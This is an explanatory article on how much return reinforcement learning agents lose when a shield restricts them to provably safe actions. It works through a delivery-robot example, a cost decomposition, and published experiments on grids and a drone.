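# The performance cost of restricting agents to provably safe actions

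## What does it mean to allow an agent only provably safe actions?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Most agents may take any available action, and their designers rely on training to make them choose well. A stricter design checks each action before the agent takes it. The checker, called a shield, allows an action only if it can prove, from a description of how the world can behave, that a specified disaster will remain avoidable afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) brought shields into machine learning, and control engineers build similar components called safety filters.

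A shield stops harmful actions, and it usually also stops some harmless ones that the checker could not prove harmless. Losing the harmless actions may make the agent worse at its job. How much worse depends on what the checker has to prove and what it can assume in the proof.

### The agent and its task

A delivery robot on a loading dock, for example, has to reach a parcel shelf near the edge, where there is a drop. If we divide the floor into cells and time into steps, we can describe the robot's state by d, the number of free cells between it and the edge, and v, its speed in cells per step. On each step it can brake (lower its speed by 1), hold its speed, or accelerate (raise it by 1), and it then rolls forward at the new speed. If it rolls further than d cells, it falls.

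After each step the robot receives a numerical reward, such as 1 for reaching the shelf and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward over an episode, here one delivery run. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ slightly below 1, so that a quick delivery counts for more than a slow one. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. A reinforcement learning agent starts with a poor policy and improves it by trial and error, towards the highest expected return.

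The standard mathematical model of an agent's decisions is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In this model, a fall is no different from any other low-reward outcome, and a robot that has to discover a drop by trial and error will eventually go over it.

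### What the checker has to prove

The safety specification states precisely what must never happen. In the dock example, the robot must never go over the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues use a somewhat wider class of conditions, those whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. Examples are "the water tank never holds less than one litre" and "an opened valve stays open for at least three seconds". "The robot eventually reaches the shelf" does not qualify, because a robot that has not arrived after a given number of steps could still arrive later.

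A robot that never moves therefore satisfies the dock's specification. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that it is rarely difficult to find some safe way to behave, such as standing still, but that customers may return a robot that does only that. The hard part is keeping the robot safe while leaving it enough freedom to be useful.

The second ingredient is the safety model, the description of the environment that the checker tests actions against. It can leave out much of the world's detail. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that must not hit buildings. Its model omits the temperature and even the drone's destination, because neither affects whether the drone crashes. But the model must include every movement the real system could make. If the dock floor is sometimes wet and a moving robot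 can slide one extra cell on any step, the model has to allow for that slide on every step, even on dry days.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines the checker as a function φ of a state and an action. It returns 1 if it has verified the action as safe in that state, and 0 otherwise. A 0 can mean either that the action is unsafe or that it is safe but the checker could not prove it.

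Take a robot with 4 free cells ahead and a speed of 2, on a day when the floor happens to be dry.

- Accelerating carries it 3 cells and leaves 1. Even the hardest braking then covers 2 more cells, so it falls. The action is unsafe.
- Holding speed carries it 2 cells and leaves 2. Braking then covers 1 more and the robot stops in time. The action is safe. But the checker has to allow for slides, and with slides the robot would travel 3 cells and then 2, one too many. So φ returns 0.
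- Braking carries it at most 2 cells, slide included, and it can stop on the next step. Here φ returns 1.

In the example, two of the three possible actions are safe, but only one of those is certified. In general, the certified actions are a subset of the safe actions, which are a subset of all actions. The checker may reject a safe action, but it never certifies an unsafe one as long as the model holds. Rejecting safe actions is called conservatism, and in the example it delays the robot. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter, which has no conservatism, as one that leaves every safe action alone and changes only the others.

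### Why one certified step leads to another

Checking actions one at a time would not keep a whole run safe if each check looked only at the next state. If the robot is 5 cells from the edge at a speed of 3, holding that speed leaves it 2 cells from the edge and still on the dock, so the check would pass. But the robot can no longer stop before the edge. Even braking as hard as it can, it would cover 2 cells on the following step and 1 on the step after that, for a total of 3.

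*The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall two metres away. It has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a collision. The set of states in which a collision is inevitable grows quickly with speed, because stopping distance rises with the square of speed. A worked example in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) uses brakes that slow a vehicle by 5 metres per second each second. At that rate, stopping takes 10 metres from a speed of 10 metres per second and 40 metres from 20 metres per second.

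The remedy is to make φ look ahead. It returns 1 only if every next state that the model allows meets two conditions: the state satisfies the specification, and at least one certified action exists there. Krasowski and colleagues then get the safety of the whole run by induction:

1. The robot starts in an allowed state that has a certified action.
2. Suppose this is also true at step t. The robot takes a certified action. By the definition of φ, every state in which it can land satisfies the specification and offers a certified action of its own.
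3. So the same is true at step t + 1, and by repetition at every later step. (If the run has a fixed end, the last state only has to satisfy the specification.)

The definition looks circular because φ appears on both sides, but Könighofer and colleagues resolve this by working backwards. Their algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which, whatever the agent does, some response by the environment leads into the set. It stops when there are no more states to add. The agent can stay safe indefinitely from any state left outside the set, and an action from such a state is certified if no response by the environment can lead into the set. This treats the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. For the dock robot, moving at a new speed u is certified exactly when d is at least u(u + 3)/2. If the model ruled out slides,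 u(u + 1)/2 would be enough.

Many systems have too many states for this. Krasowski and colleagues describe an alternative that checks actions during operation. The checker takes the proposed action, appends a backup plan such as braking to a standstill, and verifies that the combination ends somewhere the robot can remain safe indefinitely, under every behavior the model allows. If no new plan passes the check on the next step, the robot carries out the rest of the old one, so the induction still holds. However, a checker that tries only one backup plan will reject some actions that a different plan would have shown to be safe. For example, it may not let a robot pass a small obstacle at speed because the robot couldn't brake in time, even though it could swerve.

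### Replacing, projecting and masking

The checker only returns a verdict, and something has to act on it. Krasowski and colleagues sort the existing methods into three groups.

Action replacement lets the agent choose first. If φ returns 0 for the chosen action, the shield replaces it with a certified one, either drawn at random or supplied by a fail-safe controller, which on the dock would brake. Action projection also waits for the agent's choice, but it substitutes the certified action nearest to that choice, so it needs a measure of distance between actions. Steering angles and motor forces have a natural one, and a computer finds the nearest certified action by solving an optimisation problem at each step. A list of unrelated commands may have no such measure. In action masking, the shield computes the certified actions before the agent chooses, sets the probability of all others to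 zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The differences show when, for example, the robot is 5 cells from the edge at speed 2 and its policy accelerates half the time. In that state, holding speed and braking are certified, but accelerating is not.

| | Accelerate | Hold | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without a shield | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Replacement, always by braking | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
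| Replacement, by a random certified action | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

All four shields rule out the fall equally well, but the robot brakes more than three times as often with the first shield as with projection. The shields also differ in how much the checker must certify. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that replacement and projection need only one certified action. Masking needs a good part of the certified set in every state, which is easy to find with three actions but much harder with a continuous range.

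Overriding an agent also affects how it learns, because the reward results from the executed action, not the proposed one. If the agent proposes accelerating and the shield brakes instead, a learner that credits the reward to the proposed action will judge accelerating by the results of braking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends training the agent's value estimates on the executed action. For algorithms that assume all their data come from their own current policy, however, Krasowski and colleagues see a case for recording the proposed action. Projection adds a difficulty that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing. It maps many different unsafe actions to the same certified action, and they all earn the same reward, so the agent gets no signal that some of them were nearly right. Although replacement is crude,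 it performed best on average in the two control benchmarks Krasowski and colleagues used.

### Hard guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and penalties

The induction above guarantees that no violation occurs under any behaviour the model allows. This guarantee is impossible in some environments. For example, a drone that shares the sky with other aircraft cannot rule out every collision if the others may fly in any way. Könighofer and colleagues suggest accepting a low risk in such cases. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. The shield allows actions whose risk is at or below a chosen threshold, such as 0.05, but the risk over the whole run may exceed that threshold.

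Probability can also enter through the model itself. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) observe that existing shields typically assume the dynamics are known, though designers seldom know them. They instead estimate the dynamics from samples and put a margin of error around each probability. Their guarantee holds if the true values lie within those margins, and they state how confident they are that this is so. Being 99 per cent confident in the model is different from accepting a 1 per cent chance of a fall under a model known to be right, but a shield of this kind can involve both.

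An easier and far more common approach is to leave the agent unrestricted and subtract reward for accidents, but this doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose the robot gets 1 for a delivery and −1 for a fall, with γ at 0.99. A short route along the edge that ends in a fall one time in twenty is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A completely safe detour that takes 20 steps longer is worth 0.99^20, or about 0.82, so the policy with the highest return takes the edge route. Raising the penalty to 3 would reverse the choice, but the robot would still have to fall off the dock a number of times to learn that falling lowers its return. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent on a similar task, a grid with slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

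More refined versions limit the expected number of violations instead of penalizing them. Oh and colleagues correctly object that a limit on the average still allows rare catastrophes. For example, a robot that falls once in a hundred runs exactly meets a limit of 0.01 falls per run.

### What the proof takes for granted

Even a hard guarantee applies only to the model. If oil on the dock lets the robot slide two cells, or a forklift nudges it from behind, the robot can fall even though the proof is still valid. Hsu and colleagues point out that nobody is offering "absolute safety", in response to the complaint that it is an impossible standard. A guarantee covers a specified class of failures under specified operating conditions, and part of the engineer's job is to state those conditions.

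The proof also depends on the checker knowing the current state. Hess and colleagues explicitly assume that the state is measured perfectly. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a vision system. A shield can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot make the camera classify an object correctly. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, users working outside the ready-made environments have to write the function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model, which is another possible source of error.

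On the dock, a sensor error of one cell is enough to send the robot over the edge. Suppose the robot's speed is 2 and the sensor reads 5 free cells when there are 4. The checker certifies holding speed, which would be safe with 5 free cells. The robot slides and travels 3 cells, leaving 1. It then brakes but slides again, travels 2 cells and goes over the edge. The checker certified every action up to the last.

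*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, accordingly lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the things a safety filter needs. The designer can build such a bound into the checker, so that it treats every reading of 5 as a possible 4. The checker would then not certify holding speed at a reading of 5, so the robot would always have to brake there, even when the sensor was right.

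## How should the cost be measured, and where does it come from?

Running the same agent with and without a shield and comparing the returns measures the total performance loss, but doesn't separate its causes. A shielded agent may get a lower return because the specification rules out a risk that would have increased it, because the checker blocks something harmless, or because the agent has not yet learned to make the most of the actions it still has. Each cause has a different remedy, so it helps to separate them.

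### Three costs that add up

Four returns are enough to do this:

- J_all, the highest expected return that any policy can reach
- J_safe, the highest return of any policy that meets the specification
- J_cert, the highest return of any policy that uses only certified actions
- J_agent, the return that the trained agent reaches behind its shield

The specification cost is J_all − J_safe, the certification cost is J_safe − J_cert, and the learning cost is J_cert − J_agent. They add up to J_all − J_agent because J_safe and J_cert cancel. None of them can be negative. For example, the policies that use only certified actions are a subset of those that meet the specification, so the best of them cannot perform better than the best policy that meets the specification.

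Suppose the dock robot earns 100 for a delivery, minus a penalty for time and battery use, and can choose between three routes. Route A follows the edge and has a penalty of 10. One run in a hundred ends in a fall that loses the parcel, so the route is worth 0.99 × 100 − 10 = 89 on average. Route B is a long detour inland with a penalty of 30, so it is worth 70, and the checker can certify it. Route C has a penalty of 18, so it is worth 82. It crosses a roofed strip of floor that never gets wet, so the robot cannot slide there. But the safety model allows for slides everywhere, so the checker rejects Route C even though it is safe.

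Here J_all is 89, J_safe is 82 and J_cert is 70, so the specification adds 7 to the cost and certification adds 12. If the trained agent averages only 66 because it still takes some wrong turns, learning adds another 4, for a total of 23.

An engineer could recover the 12 by adding the roof to the safety model and the 4 by training the agent further. The remaining 7 is lost because the agent must never fall off the dock, so no improvement in checking or training will recover it.

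Oh and colleagues prove that the certification cost can vanish. If the filter is perfect, meaning that it changes only unsafe actions, then a learning algorithm that converges without the filter also converges with it, and in the limit the filtered agent earns as much as the best safe policy. They describe this as a complete separation of safety from performance, but they measure performance against J_safe. On the dock, the filtered agent would therefore earn 82 in the limit, not 89, and only if the filter somehow takes account of the roof. *ProSh* (2025) has a similar result for agents that must keep their expected violations below a limit. Its shield permits at least one policy that earns as much as any policy can within that limit.

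The checker also uses time and memory, which should be reported separately because they aren't measured in units of reward. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, timed several shields on small navigation and power-management tasks. The classical shield, which blocks any action that adds risk in these tasks, processed between 2,200 and 2,900 queries per second, including simulation. A more elaborate shield that revised itself after every episode processed about 700 per second in the slowest case, or one decision in under 1.5 milliseconds. No shield needed more than 500 megabytes of memory.

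In harder settings, limited computation time can reduce return. Krasowski and colleagues note that when computing the certified actions during operation takes too long, a fail-safe controller is the only feasible replacement. The robot then brakes, even though a longer computation might have found a way around.

### What the baseline pays for its failures

The figure of 89 for route A includes the loss of the parcel in a fall, but not the damage to the robot or harm to anyone underneath. If each fall does additional damage D, route A is worth 89 − 0.01D. The other two routes never fail, so their values stay the same.

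| Damage per fall (D) | Route A (risky) | Route C (safe, uncertified) | Route B (certified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 82 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 79 | 82 | 70 |
| 2,500 | 64 | 82 | 70 |

C beats A once D exceeds 700, the value of seven deliveries, while B beats A only once D exceeds 1,900. If falls are counted as causing no damage, comparing B with A shows that safety costs 19 per run. At a damage of 2,500, the same comparison shows a gain of 6, so ignoring the baseline's failures overstates the cost of safety. The certification cost, however, is 12 in every row because neither C nor B ever fails, so counting failures does not make up for a weak checker.

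The break-even damage is the return lost per run divided by the failures avoided per run, here 19/0.01. Readers can calculate it for any experiment that reports the two figures separately, however bad they think a failure is. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports average cost, violations and interventions separately. In one of its control problems, when the penalty for violations was small, the unshielded agent broke the safety rule but would have ranked first on average cost alone.

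Other comparisons either include the penalty for failures in the score or leave it out. The *GUARD* (2023) benchmark divides each agent's reward and violations by those of TRPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the constraints. If route A were the reference, a robot on route B would score about 0.79 for return and 0 for violations, and quoting only the first number would be a mistake. Oh and colleagues end one baseline's episode at its first violation, so the agent loses whatever reward it could still have collected. This penalty is rather arbitrary, since an agent that crashes on the last step loses almost nothing.

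Another option is to count only safe successes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) reports both a goal count, which includes every run that reaches the goal, and a safe goal count, which excludes runs that broke a constraint on the way. However, the safe goal count penalizes a crash no more than a timeout. The same choice between counts arises for language-model agents, whose task completion rates can include tasks they finished by unsafe means.

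In optimisation theory, a price like D is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it can stand in for a hard limit on violations. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form. If J_r(π) is a policy's expected return, J_c(π) its expected violations and d the limit, the problem is

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)].

When the penalty λ is too low, the best policy breaks the limit, so λ has to rise until the best policy stays within it. On the dock with a limit of zero, λ must reach 700, where the robot stops preferring A to C. A deployer who insists on C is therefore acting as if a fall caused damage of at least 700. A deployer who can choose only between an unshielded robot on A and a shielded robot on B, and picks the shielded one, is acting as if a fall caused damage of at least 1,900. *Chance-Constrained Stochastic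 Optimal Control via Path Integral and Finite Difference Methods* (2022) works in the other direction: it sets the penalty for a failure in advance, then tunes it until the controller is as safe as desired.

Some researchers prefer not to assign a numerical penalty to failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) accepts that weights could settle the trade-off between safety and performance, but calls this often undesirable and prefers to optimise performance among behaviours that are safe enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of networked drones, which face simultaneous limits on collisions, delays, battery reserves and radio interference, and argues that a single reward cannot cleanly express all of these. These are good reasons not to train an agent on penalties alone, but much weaker reasons to leave penalties out when comparing agents afterwards,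 because an experimenter who reports only the return has in effect set D to zero.

### Why permissiveness is not return

Permissiveness is easy to count, but it does not measure how much return an agent loses. Heck and colleagues measured it as the share of an agent's proposed actions that the shield allowed. The classical shield allowed 2 per cent in a slippery corridor with a pit and 98 per cent in a power-management task.

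The share of actions a shield allows also depends on the agent proposing them, so a low share can reflect a reckless agent as much as a strict shield. In the largest drone-delivery task, the same shield allowed 16 per cent of the actions proposed by an agent trained only for reward, 76 per cent of those proposed by an agent acting at random, and 99 per cent of those proposed by an agent trained to be cautious. Without a shield, the agent trained only for reward would have failed in 91 per cent of runs.

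A restriction can block almost every action without lowering the best achievable performance. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, studied a car paint shop that stores cars in parallel lanes and reorders them so that the painters change colour less often. With eight lanes, the controller has sixteen actions, because it can store a car in any lane or retrieve one from it. If the next car in some lane already matches the current colour, retrieving it is provably optimal, so one of their masks forbids everything else. When only one lane matches, the mask removes fifteen of the sixteen actions, yet the best achievable result is unchanged. This mask is an efficiency rule, but the same reasoning would apply to a safety rule. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) builds shields that block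 only actions that cannot belong to any safe or optimal policy, provided that the designer gives unsafe moves a low reward and ends the episode after them.

One blocked action can also make the whole task fail. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a corridor that leads to a staircase, where the agent can reach its goal only by descending. If the walk takes 99 steps and the shield certifies all of them but cannot prove that the stairs are safe, it allows 99 of 100 proposed actions and the return is still zero.

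In the Refuel task of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), an agent with uncertain movements has to reach a goal without running out of fuel. The shield makes it go back just before it could stray too far from a recharging station. In very short episodes, the shielded agent never reached the goal, while an unshielded agent took the risk and got there in under 13 steps in many but not all runs. In longer episodes, the shielded agent could keep trying until its movements happened to turn out well, and the difference faded. The performance loss from the same shield can therefore be nearly total or very small, depending on how long the agent has.

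The intervention rate is a poor measure of the performance loss for a different reason. It measures how often the shield overrides the agent, and that can fall to zero if the agent learns to choose what the shield allows, even when the shield is bad. A robot trained behind the dock's shield may learn to head for route B on its own, so the shield never intervenes. Another robot might propose route A on every run, and the shield would send it to B each time. Both robots earn 70, which is 19 less than the best unrestricted policy.

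What matters for return is whether the shield gets in the way of the best policy. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, make this precise for a training method in which a backup policy takes over whenever the agent proposes something too risky, and the agent receives a penalty. They prove that the learned policy's return falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by at most

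2P/(1 − γ) + ε.

Here P is the probability that the comparison policy would trigger an intervention at some point in its run (averaged over run lengths, with less weight on longer ones), and ε is the error from imperfect learning. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the highest possible return is 100. If P is 0.01, interventions can account for a loss of at most 2, regardless of how many other actions the rule blocks. But if P is 0.5, the first term alone reaches 100, which is already the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative.

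The first term is an upper bound on the certification cost if the comparison is the best safe policy, and on the sum of the specification and certification costs if the comparison is the best policy, safe or not.

### How a restriction can raise return

Shielded agents sometimes earn more than unshielded ones, even though none of the three costs can be negative. This is possible because experimenters rarely know J_all. They compare the shielded agent with an unshielded agent that they have also trained, and that agent has a learning cost of its own. The measured gap is

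specification cost + certification cost + learning cost with the shield − learning cost without it.

Suppose the unshielded dock robot reaches a return of only 60 out of a possible 89 by the end of training, so its learning cost is 29. The shielded robot reaches 66 and has a learning cost of 4, so the gap is 7 + 12 + 4 − 29 = −6. The shield has raised the return by 6, even though it removed the two best routes.

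Stappert and colleagues found an extreme case in a task that has little to do with safety. A company must keep its electricity load below a threshold all day and may switch off its air conditioning for at most three of the day's 96 quarter-hours. The agent gets a reward of 1 or −1 only at the end of the day. Without a mask, it solved none of 100 test days after a million training steps, even with perfect load forecasts. With a mask that let it switch off the air conditioning only at high forecast loads, it solved all 100 with perfect forecasts and between 34 and 85 with noisy ones. Weaker masks, which also allowed switching off at moderate loads, did not help.

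An unmasked agent sees the same forecast and could follow the same rule, so the mask did not make any new behaviour possible. But an untrained agent that chooses at random between "on" and "off" uses up its three switch-offs in about six steps on average, or an hour and a half. It almost never gets through a peak by luck, so it has little success to learn from. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) similarly reports that as the number of invalid actions grew, agents penalised for choosing them sometimes struggled to find even a first reward, while masking continued to work well.

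Zabounidis and colleagues identify a less obvious way unrestricted training goes wrong. A neural network uses the same weights to choose actions in every state. "Descend" is useless in the corridor, so training makes it less likely there. Because the network represents the corridor and the staircase similarly, "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase before the agent has reached it. They prove, for a simplified network, that the probability of "descend" at the staircase is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the total suppression carried over from the corridor. With ten actions and K at 5, the agent would try the stairs less than once in a thousand visits. A mask prevents this because an action the agent cannot choose receives no training update. They count an action as valid only if it is both possible and safe, so the argument covers masks that keep an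 agent out of lava as well as masks that remove pointless moves.

Some of these gains are only in learning speed. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone had to avoid a second drone that was trying to hit it. The shielded agent learned the task in a fraction of the time, but the unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward. If the experiment had stopped early, the shield would have seemed to raise the reward considerably.

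An easier search also does not make up for blocking good actions. In a third task, Stappert and colleagues had an agent reorder stock and tested two masks, one that kept orders close to the amount a standard rule recommended and one that kept them from falling below it. When delivery times varied and a lost sale cost as much as storing an item for one period, the unmasked agent had the lowest average cost, at 3.27 against 3.56 and 3.79 with the masks. When a lost sale cost four times as much, both masks helped, with average costs of 7.93 and 8.11 against 8.31 for the unmasked agent. The standard rule approaches the optimal policy as lost sales become more expensive, so the masks were probably ruling out too many good orders when lost sales cost less.

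When a restriction raises the return, the gain may last only while the restriction is in place. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), shielded agents earned more than unshielded ones during training. But when the experimenters removed the shield for evaluation, the agents that had trained without one did clearly better and violated the specification less often. One explanation, from Zabounidis and colleagues, is that an agent that never has to consider invalid actions does not learn to recognise the states in which they are invalid. The effect is not universal, since *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* found that agents trained with masks still behaved usefully without them.

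## How much return do shielded agents lose in experiments?

The first shielded agents lost no return. Alshiekh and colleagues compared agents with and without a shield in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, a water tank and a game modelled on Pac-Man. The agents learned better with the shield in all five. In some later experiments, especially on robots and control problems, shielded agents clearly lost return.

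### Grids, a car and a water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues computed each shield before training, in at most seven seconds, from a model of the environment they had written. A shield of this kind is as permissive as its model allows, so any return lost to certification must come from a model that is too coarse. The model was exact in the grid worlds, so no return was lost to certification there.

The shield did not reduce the final return in the water tank task, where a controller opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to keep the energy used for heating low. The 100-litre tank must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw off 0 to 1, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. It also forces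 the valve open when the tank is nearly empty. Between these limits the agent chooses freely. Two learning algorithms both found an optimal policy with and without the shield, so it had not blocked any action they needed, and they found the policy much sooner with it.

The simulated car had eight distance sensors and earned reward for driving clockwise around a block. Without a shield, its reward rose over time, but it was still crashing into walls when the experiment ended. With the shield, it learned faster and never crashed. The shielded Pac-Man cleared its maze in every episode.

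In the grids, the car task and Pac-Man, violations also lowered the reward. An agent therefore had to avoid them anyway to get the highest return, and the shield removed the need to learn this. In tasks like these, the safety specification reduces the highest achievable return by close to zero.

In the larger grid world, 15 by 9 cells with a moving obstacle, the choice of replacement action affected which path the agent learned. In one version, the agent submitted a ranking of three actions and the shield executed the highest one it could certify. This agent found the optimal path, as long as it received no penalty when the shield corrected it. When the agent submitted only one action, or was penalized for corrections, it settled on a worse path. The shield certified the same actions in every version, so the difference arose from learning. A ranking probably helps because the replacement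 is still an action that the agent rates highly.

Common shields replace an unsafe action without accounting for how much reward the agent can collect afterwards. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* proposes a shield that simulates a few safe steps ahead and uses the predictions to choose among the actions certified as safe. In grid worlds, even short predictions could be enough to find the optimal path.

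### Agents that cannot see everything

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* tested shielded agents on six grid tasks in which the agent does not know its exact situation. In the Obstacle task, a robot crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move has carried it. The shield tracks every position the robot could be in and allows a move only if it would be safe in every one of them.

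The experimenters trained agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a simple policy-learning algorithm. On average across the six tasks, unshielded agents violated the specification in 3,153 of those episodes and committed 1,023 violations after training. Shielded agents committed none during or after training.

The shield also raised the return in most tasks. In Obstacle, the robot receives 1,000 for reaching the exit, −1,000 for hitting a trap and −1 for each step. A robot that moves at random hits a trap after about 12 steps. With the shield, it reaches the exit after about 47 steps for a return of roughly 950, so the task is nearly solved before any learning starts.

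The shield relies on a map that the unshielded agent lacks, which could make the comparison unfair. The experimenters therefore gave an unshielded agent lists of the possible positions and allowed moves as extra inputs. In Obstacle, a shielded agent that received only the raw observations still did far better, so enforcing the restrictions helped much more than providing the information.

An unshielded agent can also become too cautious. In the Avoid task, the agent must cross a grid patrolled by other robots. It earns 1,000 for reaching the far corner, loses 1,000 if a patrol catches it and loses 1 per step. The unshielded agent learned to sit in a corner that the patrols never reach, losing 100 per episode, while the best policy earns 991. A shield that rules out capture in advance lets the agent look for a way across.

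These gains depended on how hard the tasks were to learn. When the experimenters let the agents see the full state, REINFORCE quickly found the optimal policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. The final policy then had no failures for a shield to prevent, although the shield still prevented violations during training.

The shield hardly changed the return in Evade, where the agent must reach a door before a faster robot catches it. The agent sees only two cells in each direction, but it can use a turn to scan the whole grid. An agent moving at random reached the door about 1 per cent of the time without the shield and 8 per cent with it, so even shielded agents found little reward to learn from. The shield also seldom had much to block. In one recorded run, it blocked a move south and the agent went east, which was just as good. Later it blocked both south and east, and the agent scanned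 the grid to locate the robot.

In Evade, the shield blocked some moves that had only a very low probability of leading to a collision. An unshielded agent that took these moves usually avoided a collision, so its average return barely fell. The experimenters note that blocking such moves could in principle lower the return. In the Refuel task described earlier, blocking risky moves did lower the return when episodes were very short.

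The experimenters also tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. Removing it suddenly led to 1,867 violations during the rest of training and 502 afterwards. When they applied the shield with a probability that fell gradually to zero, there were 27 violations during training and 5 afterwards, and the agents earned about as much as agents that kept the shield.

Pranger and Könighofer ran similar comparisons in MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds they built for testing shields, with five training runs per setting. In the task with slippery tiles beside lava, they used shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, which determine how far from the lava the agent has to stay. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and rarely slipped into the lava.

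Their second task used a threshold of 0, so the shield allowed no risk. The agent had to reach a goal without being caught by another robot, and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 per step. The shielded agent learned quickly, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the other robot and its reward stayed low.

The shield in this second task must have blocked some moves that were safe in practice. The other robot followed a fixed patrol route, but the safety model represented it as an opponent that might move in the worst possible way. The agent still did well, presumably because the grid had other paths to the goal.

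### Three kinds of shield on the same drone

Krasowski and colleagues made the most careful comparison of replacement, projection and masking, using two simulated control tasks, five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each combination. The first task is to balance a pendulum upright. In the second, a drone that can move only in a vertical plane has to hover at a target point despite random disturbances. The drone's state consists of its position, velocity, tilt and rate of tilt, and its controller chooses a thrust and a tilt command.

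For each task, all three kinds of shield used the same computed set of states from which a controller can stay safe indefinitely despite the disturbances.

The pendulum task was too easy to distinguish the methods. After training, most agents scored between −0.06 and −0.15 (closer to 0 is better), with or without a shield. By then the shields almost never had to correct an action, although the unshielded agents had violated the safety constraints during training.

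The differences were larger for the drone. The table shows the average reward after training for four of the algorithms. TD3 and SAC are standard algorithms for continuous actions. PPO has one version for continuous actions and another that chooses from a fixed list of actions.

| Algorithm | No shield (violation rate) | Random replacement (intervention rate) | Projection (intervention rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
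| PPO, continuous | −0.86 (94%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 (0%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) |
| TD3 | −0.90 (95%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.88 (96%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) |

No shielded agent committed a violation. The fifth algorithm, DQN, did well in every version, scoring between −0.05 and −0.15. Masking scored −0.16 with TD3, better than either of the other shields, but −0.25 with discrete PPO and −0.43 with continuous PPO.

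In three of the four rows, the shielded agents scored far higher than the unshielded ones, which had violation rates of about 95 per cent and had not learned to fly the drone. Almost any working shield would have beaten them. The remaining row, discrete PPO, is more informative because its unshielded agent learned to hover and had no violations after training. Compared with that agent, random replacement lost 0.02, masking lost 0.14 and projection lost 0.23. The shielded agents' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.15, so only the loss from projection is much larger than the noise.

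One shielded version of discrete PPO, which used random replacement and a penalty for interventions, scored −0.11, the same as the unshielded agent. The certified actions were therefore good enough to match the unshielded agent. Projection certified the same actions but scored −0.34, so nearly all of its loss was a learning cost, caused by how the shield corrected the agent during training rather than by an overly strict safety specification. The −0.34 alone would not be enough to tell these two causes apart.

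### Why replacement did best, and what a penalty adds

Projection changes the agent's action as little as possible, so the replacement is usually on the very edge of the certified set. Krasowski and colleagues observed that the drone then had fewer certified actions on its next step, and that a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave it with almost none. Small numerical errors near the edge also sometimes made the optimisation problem unsolvable, so the shield needed a fallback as well.

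Random replacement samples from all the certified actions, so it often moves the drone well away from the edge. It also makes the agent try actions it would not have proposed, and the agent can learn from the good ones. The intervention rates fit this explanation. With SAC, the projection shield still changed 52 per cent of the agent's actions after training, compared with 5 per cent for random replacement.

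To mask continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues had to approximate the set of certified actions by a box centred on the middle of the full action range. When the set had a different shape, the box left out some certified actions, which added to the return lost through certification.

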